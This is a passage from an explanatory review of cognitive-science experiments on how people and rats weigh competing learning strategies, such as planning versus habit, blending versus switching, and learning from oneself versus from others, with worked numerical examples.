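The other three experts are hierarchical. Each uses one feature as the context and learns which of the other two features to follow in each context. The correct expert uses colour, and it learns separate weights for shape and orientation in red and blue boxes. Its gate therefore depends on the current picture, whereas the flat experts' weights depend only on past results.

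Experts earn their weights through a credit rule:

credit = r if the person pressed the button that the expert rated highest, and 1 − r otherwise

Here r is 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one. Suppose the person presses button 1, which the shape expert favours, while the orientation expert favours button 2. If the press is right, only the shape expert gets credit. If it is wrong, only the orientation expert gets credit, even if the right answer was button 3.

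The model weights the experts using a softmax over their average credit. Suppose the shape and orientation experts disagree on eight trials, and the shape expert earns credit on six and the orientation expert on two. If each expert starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, their averages are 0.7 and 0.3. With a temperature of 0.2, the shape expert gets a weight of 0.88. The model blends the flat experts into one recommendation and the hierarchical experts into another, then blends those two in the same way.

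Frank and Badre fitted the model to people's choices in the 2010 experiment, with about ten adjustable parameters per person. On a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction), the model scored 0.34 in the hierarchical set and 0.19 in the flat set. A score of 0.34 means that the model typically assigned a probability of about 48% to the button a person pressed, compared with 33% for guessing. The scores include the early trials, when nobody could know the answers.

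They also tried other ways of setting the weights, including Bayesian model averaging and Doya's responsibility signal. The all-or-nothing credit rule performed best, with an *exceedance probability* (the probability that it describes more people than any alternative does) of 0.98. This does not measure the size of the advantage, and Frank and Badre call for further experiments to compare all-or-nothing credit with graded credit. All the versions blend their experts, so the comparison tests how people set the weights but not whether they blend.

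Some evidence suggests that the fitted weights reflect people's beliefs. Among the ten people who learned the hierarchical set first, those with higher final weights on hierarchical rules tended to do worse on the flat set, where no such rule exists (the correlation was −0.74). Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result makes sense if people carried over a belief in a hidden rule, which they would not have had if they had merely memorised the answers.

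### A simulated circuit that uses one hypothesis per trial

Frank and Badre's most instructive check used a simulated brain circuit in which the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control which features of a picture reach the frontal areas that guide the response. On each trial the circuit lets some features through and blocks others, partly at random. It then responds according to one hypothesis, such as "go by shape". Rewards make successful patterns more likely to recur.

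Frank and Badre treated this circuit as another participant and fitted the mixture model to its choices. The score was 0.32, close to the 0.34 for people in the hierarchical set, even though the mixture model assumes that all the experts contribute on every trial. A good fit therefore does not show that people blend the experts on every trial.

The reason is the same as in Maria's case. When she picks one expert afresh each Friday, her choices have the same probabilities as if she used a constant blend of the experts. Frank and Badre accept this and interpret their softmax weights as estimates of the probability that each expert controls the choice.

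The weights are still informative. When Frank and Badre disconnected the circuit's shape input, the fitted weight of the shape expert dropped almost to zero and the other weights stayed as they were. In another test they removed the connections that let one feature determine which of the others gets through, and the fitted weight of the hierarchical experts was lower than in intact circuits. This difference appeared after about 150 trials, whereas a reliable difference in accuracy took about 300. So the fitted weights can show which hypotheses guide behaviour, sometimes before accuracy does, but not whether those hypotheses act together or in turn.

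The fitted weights are similarly ambiguous early in learning. In some people, the weight of the hierarchical experts starts low and rises late, in one case only after 200 trials. Taken literally, this means that the person was gathering evidence for a rule they hardly used, but they may not have thought of the rule until then.

### Three or four strategies, with one in control

Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, argue that people monitor several strategies and give one of them full control. In their first experiment, 22 people saw one of three digits on each trial and pressed one of four buttons. The correct button for a digit brought a reward 90% of the time, and the others 10% of the time. Every 36 to 54 trials, the correct button for every digit changed without warning. In one session the same three sets of correct buttons kept returning, while in the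 other nearly every change brought a new set.

After a change, the share of right answers rose from about 2% to about 90% in 30 trials, and it rose faster when the sets were familiar. People seem to have stored each familiar set as a whole. Just after a familiar set returned, a right answer for one digit made a right answer on the next trial more likely, even if the next digit was different. The three sets had no answers in common, so a single reward was good evidence of which set was back. If someone had learned each digit separately, a reward for one digit would not have helped them with the other two.

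Collins and Koechlin explain this with a model called PROBE, whose central idea is *absolute reliability*, the probability that a strategy fits the current situation, allowing for the possibility that no known strategy does. In most of the models described so far, reliability is a running estimate of error. In PROBE, a strategy takes control when its reliability is above 0.5, meaning it is more likely right than wrong. Only one strategy can meet this standard at a time. If none does, the person builds a new strategy and tries it out.

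Suppose a person knows strategies A and B and is acting on A. The probabilities are 0.8 that A fits, 0.1 that B fits and 0.1 that neither does. The person presses the button that A recommends and gets no reward. The probability of this outcome is 0.1 if A fits and 0.9 if B fits. If neither fits, the model treats reward and no reward as equally likely, so the probability is 0.5. Multiplying these by the initial probabilities and rescaling gives 0.36 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.23 for neither (ignoring the small chance that the situation changes between trials). In a model that compares only A with B, B would now be more likely, by 0.53 to 0.47. In PROBE, neither strategy reaches 0.5, so the person builds a new one.

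The new strategy starts with a reliability between one third and a lower limit that depends on how many strategies the person is already monitoring. It controls behaviour while it learns. If its reliability passes 0.5 first, the person keeps it. If an older strategy passes 0.5 first, the person returns to that one and discards the new one. Koechlin (2014), in *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making*, notes that this kind of control produces abrupt changes in behaviour, which experimenters often see in rodents, monkeys and people.

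Collins and Koechlin compared PROBE with three alternatives. One was an ordinary reward learner with a single set of values. The MAX model builds a new strategy only when no existing one predicts better than chance, and keeps it without a trial period. The FORGET model has a fixed number of strategies, picks one by softmax and lets unused ones fade. PROBE fitted best by every criterion, including one that penalises extra parameters. Only PROBE reproduced both the faster recovery with familiar sets and the link between successive right answers. MAX and FORGET could produce these effects if they monitored three or more strategies, but they then kept giving old answers for much too long when the sets were new.

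In a second experiment, with 49 other people, the colour of the digit showed which set of answers applied. People started to adjust on the first trial after a change, before any feedback. When a familiar set returned in new colours, they recovered about as fast as with the old colours, and faster than with a new set. So they had not simply learned an answer for each combination of digit and colour. PROBE again fitted the data best.

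People monitored an estimated 3.3 strategies in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second. Both experiments used three returning sets, so the estimates might have reflected that number. Collins and Koechlin therefore tested 30 more people with four returning sets. The estimate barely changed, at 3.4, and people did no better than when every set was new. This supports a limit of about three established strategies, or four counting one still being tested.

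PROBE also accounts for differences between people. About a third of the participants in the first two experiments could not recall the returning sets. They recovered no faster with familiar sets than with new ones, but in the second experiment they adapted to new sets faster than the other participants. In the fitted model, they have a stronger tendency to stick with a newly built strategy, but they monitor as many strategies as the others.

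The overall comparison is weaker evidence against blending than it seems, because MAX and FORGET also act on one strategy at a time. PROBE beats them because of how it evaluates and creates strategies. The direct evidence comes from a variant of PROBE that blends the strategies' recommendations, weighted by reliability. This variant fitted best when it monitored only one strategy, and it failed to explain the advantage of familiar sets. However, it also let every strategy learn from every outcome, whereas in PROBE only the strategy in control learns. The extra learning could have caused the failure by making the strategies too similar. Collins and Koechlin tried both ways of learning in FORGET and found almost no difference, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out for the blend.

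In PROBE, a new strategy also starts as a blend, a weighted mixture of the strategies in long-term memory plus noise. The noise was large when the model was fitted to data, so people mostly began by responding almost at random. But when a cue points to two old strategies, the new one can combine them and then determine choices by itself.

Later work from Frank's group uses a mixture model for a related problem, how people apply old knowledge in a new setting. In Franklin and Frank (2020), *Generalizing to generalize*, people moved a marker around a grid to find a reward, and had to learn which keys moved the marker and which goal gave the reward. Keys and goals could be linked, as when one set of keys always went with one goal, or they could vary separately. The model has one expert that transfers keys and goals together and another that transfers them separately, with a learned weight between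 them. People favoured whichever method suited the earlier settings, and showed a mixture when the evidence was ambiguous. No single fixed method explained all three experiments. This is good evidence that people adjust the weight, but a mixture in the results could again come from people who alternate between methods or who differ from one another.

### Where a sound seems to come from

A blend of two responses is easier to detect when people respond on a continuous scale, because blending two positions gives a third position between them. Wozny, Beierholm and Shams (2010), in *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception*, used such a scale in an experiment with 146 people. On most trials, participants saw a brief flash and heard a brief burst of noise, each from one of five positions, and reported where each had come from. The flash and the noise could come from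 the same source or from separate ones. People locate flashes far more precisely than sounds, so if the source is shared, the best estimate of the sound's position is close to the flash.

Suppose the best estimate of a sound's location is 12° to the right of a flash if the two have separate sources, and 1° to the right if they share one. The evidence makes separate sources 70% likely. Someone who *averages* reports 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 1 = 8.7°. Someone who uses *selection* reports 12°, the estimate under the more likely explanation. Someone who uses *probability matching* draws an explanation at random according to its probability, and so reports 12° on 70% of such trials and 1° on the rest. The mean report under matching is also 8.7°, so mean reports alone can't distinguish matching from averaging.

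The spread of the reports better distinguishes the three strategies. Averaging usually produces one cluster between the two estimates, while matching produces two. Selection often produces two as well, because the perceived position of the sound varies from trial to trial and sometimes makes a shared source the more likely explanation. But the gap between the clusters is clearer with selection, because the person never acts on the less likely explanation.

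Wozny and colleagues fitted all three models to each participant and could classify 110 of them with confidence. Matching was the best fit for 75% of these people, averaging for 16% and selection for 9%. So 84% seemed to act on one explanation per trial, and most of them drew it at random, much as Frank and Badre's circuit does. Across all 146 participants, matching was still the most common best fit, at 64%, with averaging and selection at 18% each. Allowing for a bias towards one explanation in the selection model changed the results little.

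Matching is a surprising strategy because it seems to sacrifice accuracy. If a green light comes on 70% of the time and a blue one 30%, always predicting green is right 70% of the time. Matching, which means predicting green on a random 70% of trials and blue on the rest, is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Wozny and colleagues suggest that matching helps people find patterns when the world may be changing. They also cite an earlier study of sounds and flashes in which the reports of 19 people formed single clusters, as averaging predicts, and they do not claim that everyone matches in every perceptual task.

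Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, tested a related form of matching, in which people choose each answer as often as it is likely to be correct. They showed people the same trials twice. If the probabilities of two answers are 0.7 and 0.3, a person who matches will give the same answer both times only 58% of the time. Practised observers were more consistent than matching predicts. This counts against matching as a general account of perception, but it doesn't overturn Wozny's earlier result, because Wozny's participants seemed to match their explanations rather than their answers, and they had only ten practice trials.

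### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies often use the order of the choices to look for switching. In a *hidden Markov model*, a person is always in one of several unobserved states, each with its own pattern of responses, and moves between them with certain probabilities. If the probability of staying in a state is 0.9, stretches in that state last ten trials on average, and the choices within a stretch are more alike than they would be under a constant blend of the patterns.

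*Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) and *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) both use models of this kind with two states, engaged and lapsed. In the 2025 model, a person in the lapsed state accumulates no evidence for either answer and in effect guesses. Such a model is well suited to detecting lapses of attention, but it does not test whether people alternate between two sensible rules.

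*Beyond reward learning deficits* examines how long people repeat a choice before changing it. If the probability of changing is the same on every trial, the lengths of these runs follow an exponential distribution. Two strategies with different probabilities of changing produce a mixture of two exponentials. The paper concludes that people with early psychosis explored more than other participants because their strategy was unstable. But someone using a single strategy can change more often at some times than others, for instance when two options have similar values, so variation in run length does not establish that there are two strategies.

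Other recent studies still rely on overall fit. In *Metacognitive efficiency in learned value-based choice*, the experimenters told participants that the better option would change every 18 to 22 trials. A mixture model that combined learned values with inference about the current state predicted choices better than a model with learned values alone on one standard criterion (193 against 224, where lower is better). On a criterion that penalised the mixture's extra parameters more heavily, the advantage was not significant (213 against 232). Even a clear advantage in fit would not have resolved the problem that Frank and Badre's circuit exposed.

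Ramadan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, tested directly whether people weigh all the possibilities at once. Their 47 participants had to infer the path of an invisible ball through an H-shaped maze. The ball went left or right and then up or down, and clicks marked the turns and the exit. The arms had different lengths, so the times between clicks were clues to the path. The best method is to compare all four paths against both time intervals. A simpler method is to choose a side after the first interval and then choose up or down on that side. People's choices best fitted a third method, in which they committed to one side but reconsidered if the second interval fitted neither of its exits.

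Eye movements from four further participants supported this. Their gaze often moved to one side early in a trial and sometimes jumped to the other side later, mostly when the first decision was hard. Ramadan and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on the task. The networks reproduced human behaviour only when they were limited in parallel processing, reconsidering and memory, so commitment may be a sensible response to limited capacity. This need not conflict with the finding that people monitor three or four strategies, because participants in Collins and Koechlin's task had dozens of trials to compare them, while the ball crossed the maze in a second or two.

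Ashby tested models of switching and blending on three tasks in which people sort items into two categories. In each task, people can use a simple rule about one dimension, such as size, or rely on gradual *procedural* learning, which can combine two dimensions without an explicit rule.

| Task | Accuracy of the best simple rule | Best possible accuracy | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories hardly overlap | 82% | 99.7% | Most moved to a procedural strategy |
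| Categories overlap heavily | 56% | 69% | About 70% kept to a simple rule |
| A simple rule is best for some items, a procedural strategy for others | 90% | 100% | Most kept to a simple rule, and 2 of 53 seemed to switch from trial to trial |

None of the existing models passed all three tests, whether they switched freely between the two systems or blended them. The models that passed include a penalty for switching, and they move to the procedural system only when the rule's accuracy falls below a set level and the procedural system is already doing reasonably well. The evidence from the second task is weak because it had only ten participants. In the third task, a simple rule was right 90% of the time, so people had little to gain from switching. The simulations were also scored only on which strategy dominated the last 100 trials, and they assumed that both systems had finished learning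 before the first trial.

In Ashby's successful models, as in PROBE, the strategy in control stays there while it does well enough, even if another might do better. When that strategy starts to fail, PROBE can switch to an untested one at once, whereas Ashby's models keep the failing rule in control until the procedural system has proved reliable in the background.

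## Experiments that set planning against habit

Daw, Niv and Dayan based their 2005 theory largely on experiments in which rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. An experimenter can spoil the food only once, so each rat provides a single comparison, not the series of choices needed to estimate the weight it gives to planning and habit. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task for people in which planning and habit repeatedly lead to different choices. Many later studies use this *two-step task* or a variant of it.

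### One rare trial

Seventeen people each played 201 trials. They first chose between two symbols, X and Y. X led to a pink screen on 70% of trials and to a blue screen on the other 30%, and Y did the opposite. Each screen offered two more symbols, and the person chose one and either won money or got nothing. The chances of winning with the four second-stage symbols drifted separately between 25% and 75%, so there was always something to learn. People were told that each first-stage symbol led mainly to one screen and that this would never change, but they had to find out which symbol led mainly to which screen.

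Suppose someone chooses X, lands on the blue screen against the odds, and wins. A habit learner (the model-free expert) raises the stored value of X because choosing it led to a reward, and so becomes more likely to choose X again. A planner (the model-based expert) raises the value of the winning blue symbol. Y usually leads to the blue screen, so the planner becomes more likely to choose Y.

To put numbers on this, let every value start at 0.5, count a win as 1, and let each value move halfway towards the outcome. The habit learner's value for X rises to 0.75, while Y stays at 0.5. The value of the winning blue symbol also rises to 0.75, and the planner computes the values of X and Y from the best symbol on each screen:

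value of X = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of Y = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

So the habit learner now prefers X by 0.25, and the planner prefers Y by 0.10. If X had led to the pink screen as usual, both would have preferred X after the win. Only the rare trials separate them:

| What happened after the first choice | Habit learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeats more | Repeats more |
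| Rare transition, win | Repeats more | Repeats less |
| Common transition, no win | Repeats less | Repeats less |
| Rare transition, no win | Repeats less | Repeats more |

People's choices showed both patterns. Overall, they were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, and this effect was clear in 14 of the 17 people individually. The effect of a win also depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as it would for a planner. This dependence was clear in ten people, seven of whom showed both effects.

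### A fixed weight for each person

To measure the balance, Daw and colleagues fitted a *hybrid model* that blends the two experts' values for each of the first symbols:

Q(X) = w × Q(planner, X) + (1 − w) × Q(habit, X)

The weight w is the planner's share of control. A softmax turns the blended values into a choice, with a small bonus for repeating the previous choice. The weight affects only the first choice, because at the second stage there is nothing left to plan and both experts estimate the chance of winning.

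The median weight was 0.39, and the middle half of the group had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. In the example, the median weight gives blended values of 0.68 for X and 0.57 for Y. With a temperature of 0.2, close to the typical fitted value, and no repetition bonus, someone with the median weight repeats X 64% of the time after the rare win, compared with 72% after a common win. This one trial would make Y the more likely choice only if the weight exceeded 0.71.

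The hybrid model, which combines planning and habit, fitted better than a pure planner or a pure habit learner. In an analysis that let the best model differ from person to person, the hybrid had a 92% chance of being the most common one, but it was the best model for only an estimated 48% of people. Pure habit learning came next, at 18%. The group therefore included people who combined planning and habit as well as people whose choices were better described by other models.

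Here too, blending the experts and picking one of them afresh on each trial would look almost the same. In the example, someone who follows the planner on a random 39% of trials and the habit learner on the rest repeats X 62% of the time after the rare win, compared with 64% for someone who blends the two. This difference is too small to detect in an experiment with 201 trials per person.

Daw and colleagues also treated each person's weight as constant throughout the experiment. They reasoned that the drifting payoffs would keep the relative uncertainty of the two systems roughly stable, and they found no trend towards habit as people gained practice. The study therefore supports a mixture but provides little evidence about arbitration, which requires the weight to change in response to something, such as a shift in relative uncertainty.

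### What moves the weight

People plan less when they are distracted. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) reviews an experiment in which people had to keep two numbers in mind during some trials of the two-step task. On those trials, their choices showed strong signs of habit and almost none of planning. Children also show almost no planning in the task, and adults who do worse on tests of handling conflicting responses tend to plan less. These findings indicate that planning uses limited mental resources, but they don't show whether people who have those resources also weigh the benefits of planning against the effort.

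Kool and colleagues propose that people track how much reward planning and habit each tend to yield in the current task, subtract a penalty from planning's total, and rely on planning when its total is still higher. If so, raising the stakes should increase planning, but only in tasks where planning yields more reward than habit.

Surprisingly, the original two-step task does not set planning against habit, because both strategies win about equally often. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* (2015), Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated a planner and a habit learner, each with the best settings for the task. The planner won on 55.7% of trials and the habit learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices at both stages. The task involves too much chance for planning to help. The better second-stage screen is often only slightly better than the other, and 30% of first choices lead to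 the screen the player was not aiming for.

Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, therefore compared the original task with one in which planning earns more reward than habit. In the new task, each trial starts from one of two screens, each showing its own pair of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to the first planet and the other to the second. The planets' rewards drift over time. A planner who has just found a good reward on one planet can return there from either screen, whereas a habit learner has to learn the value of each ship separately. A cue shows whether the stakes on a trial are low or high.

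Higher stakes increased planning among the 98 people in the new task but not among the 100 in the original one. The new-task result held in a stricter check that let every parameter of the model change with the stakes. In that check, the median weight of planning in the new task rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes. In the original task it rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but this change was not statistically reliable and was significantly smaller than the change in the new task. People in both tasks followed the learned values more consistently when the stakes were high, so those in the original task had noticed the cue even though they did not plan more.

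This result is hard to explain by reliability alone, because the cue signals what the next choice is worth but does not change how accurate either expert's predictions have been. However, Kool and colleagues fitted a model with only one weight for each level of stakes, so it cannot show whether reliability also changed the weight from trial to trial. Stakes and reliability could easily both affect it.

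In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn, without a cue, how much to plan. Their 140 participants played a similar spaceship game. For the first 125 trials, one group saw the same pair of ships as on the previous trial 80% of the time, while for the other group the pair switched 80% of the time. In simulations, planning increased earnings only when the pairs switched often. Both groups then played another 125 trials in which repetitions and switches were equally common. The group that had seen more switches planned 0.4 standard deviations more in this second phase.

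Held and colleagues interpret this as a comparison of costs and benefits, but a rule based on reliability could produce the same result. When the pairs alternate, more time passes between two choices from the same pair, so the planets' payoffs drift further. The habit learner's predictions then become less accurate, and the rule would shift control to the planner. If the weights shift back slowly, the difference would carry over into the second phase.

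Kim and colleagues varied the reliability of the planner's predictions and the complexity of the task separately. Their 24 participants made two choices in a row to win silver, red or blue tokens, whose cash values changed on every trial. In some blocks, a choice led to its usual next screen 90% of the time. In others, the two possible screens were equally likely, which made the planner's predictions much less reliable. The second screen offered two options in the simple blocks and four in the complex ones.

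Kim and colleagues found that complexity pushed people towards planning, although they had expected it to overwhelm the planner and push people towards habit. They compared 117 versions of the arbitration model of Lee and colleagues, and in the best one complexity speeds up the shift from habit to planning. Participants' choices also came closer to those of an ideal planner in the complex blocks, after a correction for the number of options. But when the task's transitions were also unpredictable, people fell back on habit. It seems that planning in a complicated situation was worth the extra effort only if its predictions were accurate.

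Twenty-two of the participants did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, an area low on the side of the frontal lobe, rose and fell with the reliability of both systems, and most closely with that of the more reliable system at the time. Complexity had no detectable effect of its own in this area, but it weakened the reliability signal. The model that included complexity matched activity there better than the one with reliability alone.

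More options make planning harder, but they also give the habit learner less experience with each option, so its stored values improve more slowly, as with the rats that worked for two different foods. The experiment changes both at once, so it is hard to separate their effects. Still, the results make it difficult to defend the simple idea that people plan less whenever planning takes more work.

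Together, the experiments suggest that reliability is one of several influences on the weight. In the original task, planning and habit earn the same reward, and people relied mostly on habit. This fits the 2021 proposal's claim that the simpler expert should have more control when two experts do equally well. These conclusions assume that the fitted weight measures planning.

### Habits that look like plans

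A person who learns nothing can produce the pattern that researchers treat as a sign of planning. Suppose the symbols on the pink screen always pay 80% of the time and those on the blue screen 20%. Someone who likes X picks it on a random 80% of trials and ignores every outcome. After a win, this person repeats the previous choice 76% of the time if the transition was common, but only 50% of the time if it was rare. Without a win, the figures are 50% after a common transition and 76% after a rare one.

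This happens because the transition and outcome of a trial are related to which symbol the person chose. X usually leads to the screen that pays well, so wins after common transitions come mostly from trials with X, which this person tends to choose again. Wins after rare transitions come from X and Y equally often.

Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, found the same problem in simulated habit learners, which gradually come to prefer the symbol that leads to the better screen. They remove the false sign of planning by including in the statistical analysis which symbol the person chose first and which screen followed. The original task largely avoids the problem because its payoffs drift around 50%, but many variants have more unequal or more stable payoffs. Akam and colleagues had found the problem in a simplified version for animals and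 confirmed that a similar correction works.

The correction does not rule out more complex habits. Akam and colleagues describe a learner that treats the last trial as a cue and learns what to do after each kind of trial, such as "after a win on the blue screen, choose Y". It switches after a rare win, as a planner does, but without looking ahead. Another learner estimates which screen currently pays better and has a fixed response for each case. Both earn more than an ordinary habit learner in the simplified version of the task, so an animal with thousands of trials of practice has a good reason to adopt one of them.

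This is a serious worry for studies of well-trained animals, but less so for most studies of people, who play a few hundred trials at most and hear in advance how the task works. Akam and colleagues accept that there is strong evidence of planning in people given such instructions. But they suggest that these shortcuts may explain how apparent planning becomes automatic after long practice.

### Plans that look like habits

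Errors can also occur in the opposite direction. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) reported that people given clearer instructions for the two-step task looked almost entirely model-based. In *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024) list this study among several in which planning dominated. The others were in rats.

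A misunderstanding can easily make a planner look like a habit learner. Suppose someone thinks that X and Y sometimes swap destinations and takes a rare transition as a sign that they just have. If a rare transition leads from X to the blue screen and a win, this person plans to return there by choosing X again, as a habit learner would. A fitted weight of 0.39 could therefore come from people who always plan but misunderstand the task. Daw and colleagues had told their participants that the transitions would not change, although some may have doubted it or forgotten. However, clearer instructions might encourage people to make the effort to plan. If so, the original participants did rely on habit, and the clearer instructions changed the weight instead of correcting a mistake in measuring it.

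In a related objection, discussed by Morris and Cushman (2019) in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences*, Dezfouli and Balleine argue that apparent habits in the two-step task are really *action sequences*. A person might decide at the start to press left and then right, whichever screen appears. If the sequence wins, the person notes that it led to money and repeats it, so the next trial begins with the same first choice even if the win followed a rare transition. On this account, people choose by the expected results of whole sequences, and no model-free expert is involved.

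Morris and Cushman point out that this explanation works only if people treat all wins as the same result. That is plausible in the original task, where a trial can end in only two ways. They replaced these two outcomes with payoffs from −5 to 5 points, so that it makes more sense to remember what each final option is worth than to track eleven possible results for each sequence. Someone who plans sequences in this way would respond to a rare win as an ordinary planner would, by choosing the sequence that usually leads to the winning option. In two experiments, participants still tended to repeat a first choice that had paid off after a rare transition, so sequences cannot explain all of their apparent habits. The participants also showed clear signs of using sequences, which the standard hybrid model leaves out.

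### Experts that may not be experts

The side and repetition biases that Colas and colleagues call "nonexperts" can also distort the fitted weight. The hybrid model includes a bonus for repeating the last choice, and Kool and colleagues accounted separately for repeating a spaceship and repeating a key press. This may not be enough, because key presses in Colas and colleagues' reward-learning task still influenced choices several trials later. People in that task differed about as much in these biases as they did in learning.

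Such biases are easy to mistake for learned values. The option someone has chosen most in the last few trials has usually also paid well, so a repeater and a habit learner often favour the same choice. If a model has no term for long-lasting repetition, fitting it may attribute some of that repetition to the habit learner and underestimate the weight of planning. Colas and colleagues used a different task, so the size of this error in two-step studies is unknown.

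*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025) raises a more radical possibility, based on seven datasets from other learning tasks. When people had only a few things to learn, past rewards guided their choices. As the number grew, the effect of rewards weakened or disappeared. A mixture of two processes explained this best. One is working memory, which uses rewards but holds only a little information, and only briefly. The other is a slow process that strengthens whatever choice a person makes, whether or not it is rewarded. Together they produce behavior much like a model-free learner's, although neither process works like one. If the same is true in the two-step task, people do use a mixture, but not of the processes that the hybrid model assumes.

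### Letting the weights jump

A model with fixed weights can mislead even when it includes the right experts. Venditto and colleagues simulated an agent that planned for some stretches of trials, repeated its earlier choices for others, and favoured one side for the rest. A model with fixed weights described this agent as a steady mixture of the three. To avoid this error, the researchers combined a mixture of experts with a hidden Markov model, so that the weights jump whenever the hidden state changes.

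They applied the model to 20 rats in a two-step task in which the animals poked their noses into lit ports to get water. Each first choice led to its usual outcome port 80% of the time. One outcome port paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swapped without warning. The model had five components:

- a planner that learns from rewards
- a habit learner that learns from rewards
- a tendency to repeat or avoid recent choices
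- a tendency to return to or avoid recent outcome ports
- a fixed preference for the left or right

Letting the weights switch abruptly between states improved the predictions modestly. Compared with a fixed-weight model, the two-state model assigned a typical probability to the rat's actual choice that was 0.77% higher, the three-state model 1.15% higher and the four-state model 1.37% higher. Adding a fifth state brought no reliable gain. Venditto and colleagues focused on the three-state model because the fourth state varied a lot between rats.

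The three states tended to follow one another over a session. At first the rats often chose the port they had not visited recently, as though exploring. They then relied more on planning from rewards, and the weight on planning rose from 0.78 to 1.47 (in this model the weights need not sum to one). Late in the session the influence of planning fell again and the rats repeated their choices more, perhaps because they were no longer thirsty. The states also predicted changes in the rats' response times and in the activity of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, although the model had used neither kind of data, which makes it more likely that the states correspond to something real in the animal.

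The weight of the reward-based habit learner stayed close to zero in all three states (0.10, 0.06 and 0.07), so the expected contest between planning and habit did not appear. With fixed weights, removing the planner reduced the quality of the predictions by 3.1%, whereas removing this habit learner reduced it by only 0.03%. The rats instead shifted between exploring, planning and repeating. However, a hidden Markov model can describe change only as a series of jumps, so it will divide a session into separate states even if a rat loses interest in water gradually.

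### Letting a network find the rule

In all the models so far, researchers wrote the experts by hand. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, inferred the learning rule from data instead. A recurrent neural network keeps one running number per unit and updates these numbers after every trial. Training adjusts these updates until the network predicts a person's or an animal's choices as well as possible. Most such networks are too large to understand, but Ji-An and colleagues often used only one to four units.

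A network with two units predicted the choices of four rats in a two-step task about as well as any larger network. Across the animal tasks, the networks outperformed more than 30 hand-built models, including planners, habit learners and ideal Bayesian observers. For 1,961 people who had played the original two-step task, networks with two to four units predicted choices better than any hand-built model with the same number of variables updated over time. Networks with five to 20 units did best.

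Ji-An and colleagues always tested the networks on choices held out of training, so these flexible models are unlikely to have done better just by fitting noise. On artificial choices generated from hand-built models, the networks matched the model that had generated them but did not beat it. So when a network beats the hand-built models on real choices, those models are probably missing something. Across the tasks, the missing features included learning rates that change from trial to trial and a situation-dependent tendency to repeat choices.

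The method needs a lot of data. For an individual animal, the networks outperformed hand-built models only with 500 to 3,000 trials of data, and the people in these studies had completed 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained one large network on everyone's data, then trained a small network for each person to imitate the large network's predictions for that person. This worked well, but each small network also reflects patterns from other people's data, so it is weaker evidence about that individual's strategy.

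These results count against the exact form of the hand-built models more than against mixtures in general, because a small network can behave as a mixture of experts with moving weights, and training may produce one. The number of units the networks needed is more informative. For most of the animals in the simpler tasks, one or two were enough, each holding one running quantity. A planner and a habit learner each need at least one such quantity, to record how much they prefer one option to the other, and a weight that changes with experience needs another. That leaves little room for arbitration between the two in the rats' choices, in line with the near-absence of reward-based habit that Venditto and colleagues found. Slow changes of state during a session remain possible, because they improved Venditto's predictions by only about 1%, an effect that data from four rats could easily miss.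 The networks that best predicted people's choices had five to 20 units, which is more than enough for two experts and a moving weight.

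## Experiments on learning from oneself and from others

In the two-step task, planning and habit learn from the same choices and rewards, so it is hard to make one less reliable without affecting the other. Maria's two experts are easier to separate. An experimenter can make her friend's choices harder to interpret while leaving her own meals as informative as before, then test whether her own experience gains influence. It should if control depends on relative reliability.

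### Tokens and boxes

In a 2024 experiment, Charpentier and colleagues separated learning from oneself from learning from others. A first sample of 126 people and a second of 493 took part online. On each of 160 trials, participants watched another player choose one of two boxes and get an orange or a blue token from it. They then chose a token colour themselves and won either nothing or up to 99 points. At any given time, one colour gave points more often than the other. The other player knew which colour that was, but had to learn which box was more likely to contain it.

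Participants could learn the better colour from their own wins and losses or by working out which colour the other player wanted. If that player got an orange token from a box and then chose the same box again, orange was probably the better colour. If the player switched boxes, the better colour was probably blue. Participants were told that the other player was a recording of a real participant, but the choices came from a simple learning program.

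Charpentier and colleagues separately varied how much participants could learn from their own rewards and by watching. They varied the first by having the better colour give a reward either 80% or 60% of the time, and the second by having each box give its main colour either 80% or 60% of the time. The better colour also changed during every block of 20 trials and again between blocks.

The task was hard, and participants in the second sample chose the better colour on only 60% of trials. Nobody told participants when the probabilities changed, so the main analysis classified each trial by what the participant had just seen. A participant's own experience counted as clear if the last two outcomes pointed to the same colour. Observation counted as clear if the last two tokens were consistent about which box held which colour. These classifications predicted choices better than the hidden probabilities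 did.

When people's own experience and their observation of others pointed to different colours, people in both samples tended to follow whichever was clearer. Separate estimates of each source's influence only partly fit the prediction that people weight sources by their relative reliability. When people's own experience was unclear, it lost influence and observation gained some, as predicted. But when observation was unclear, people's own experience lost a little influence instead of gaining any.

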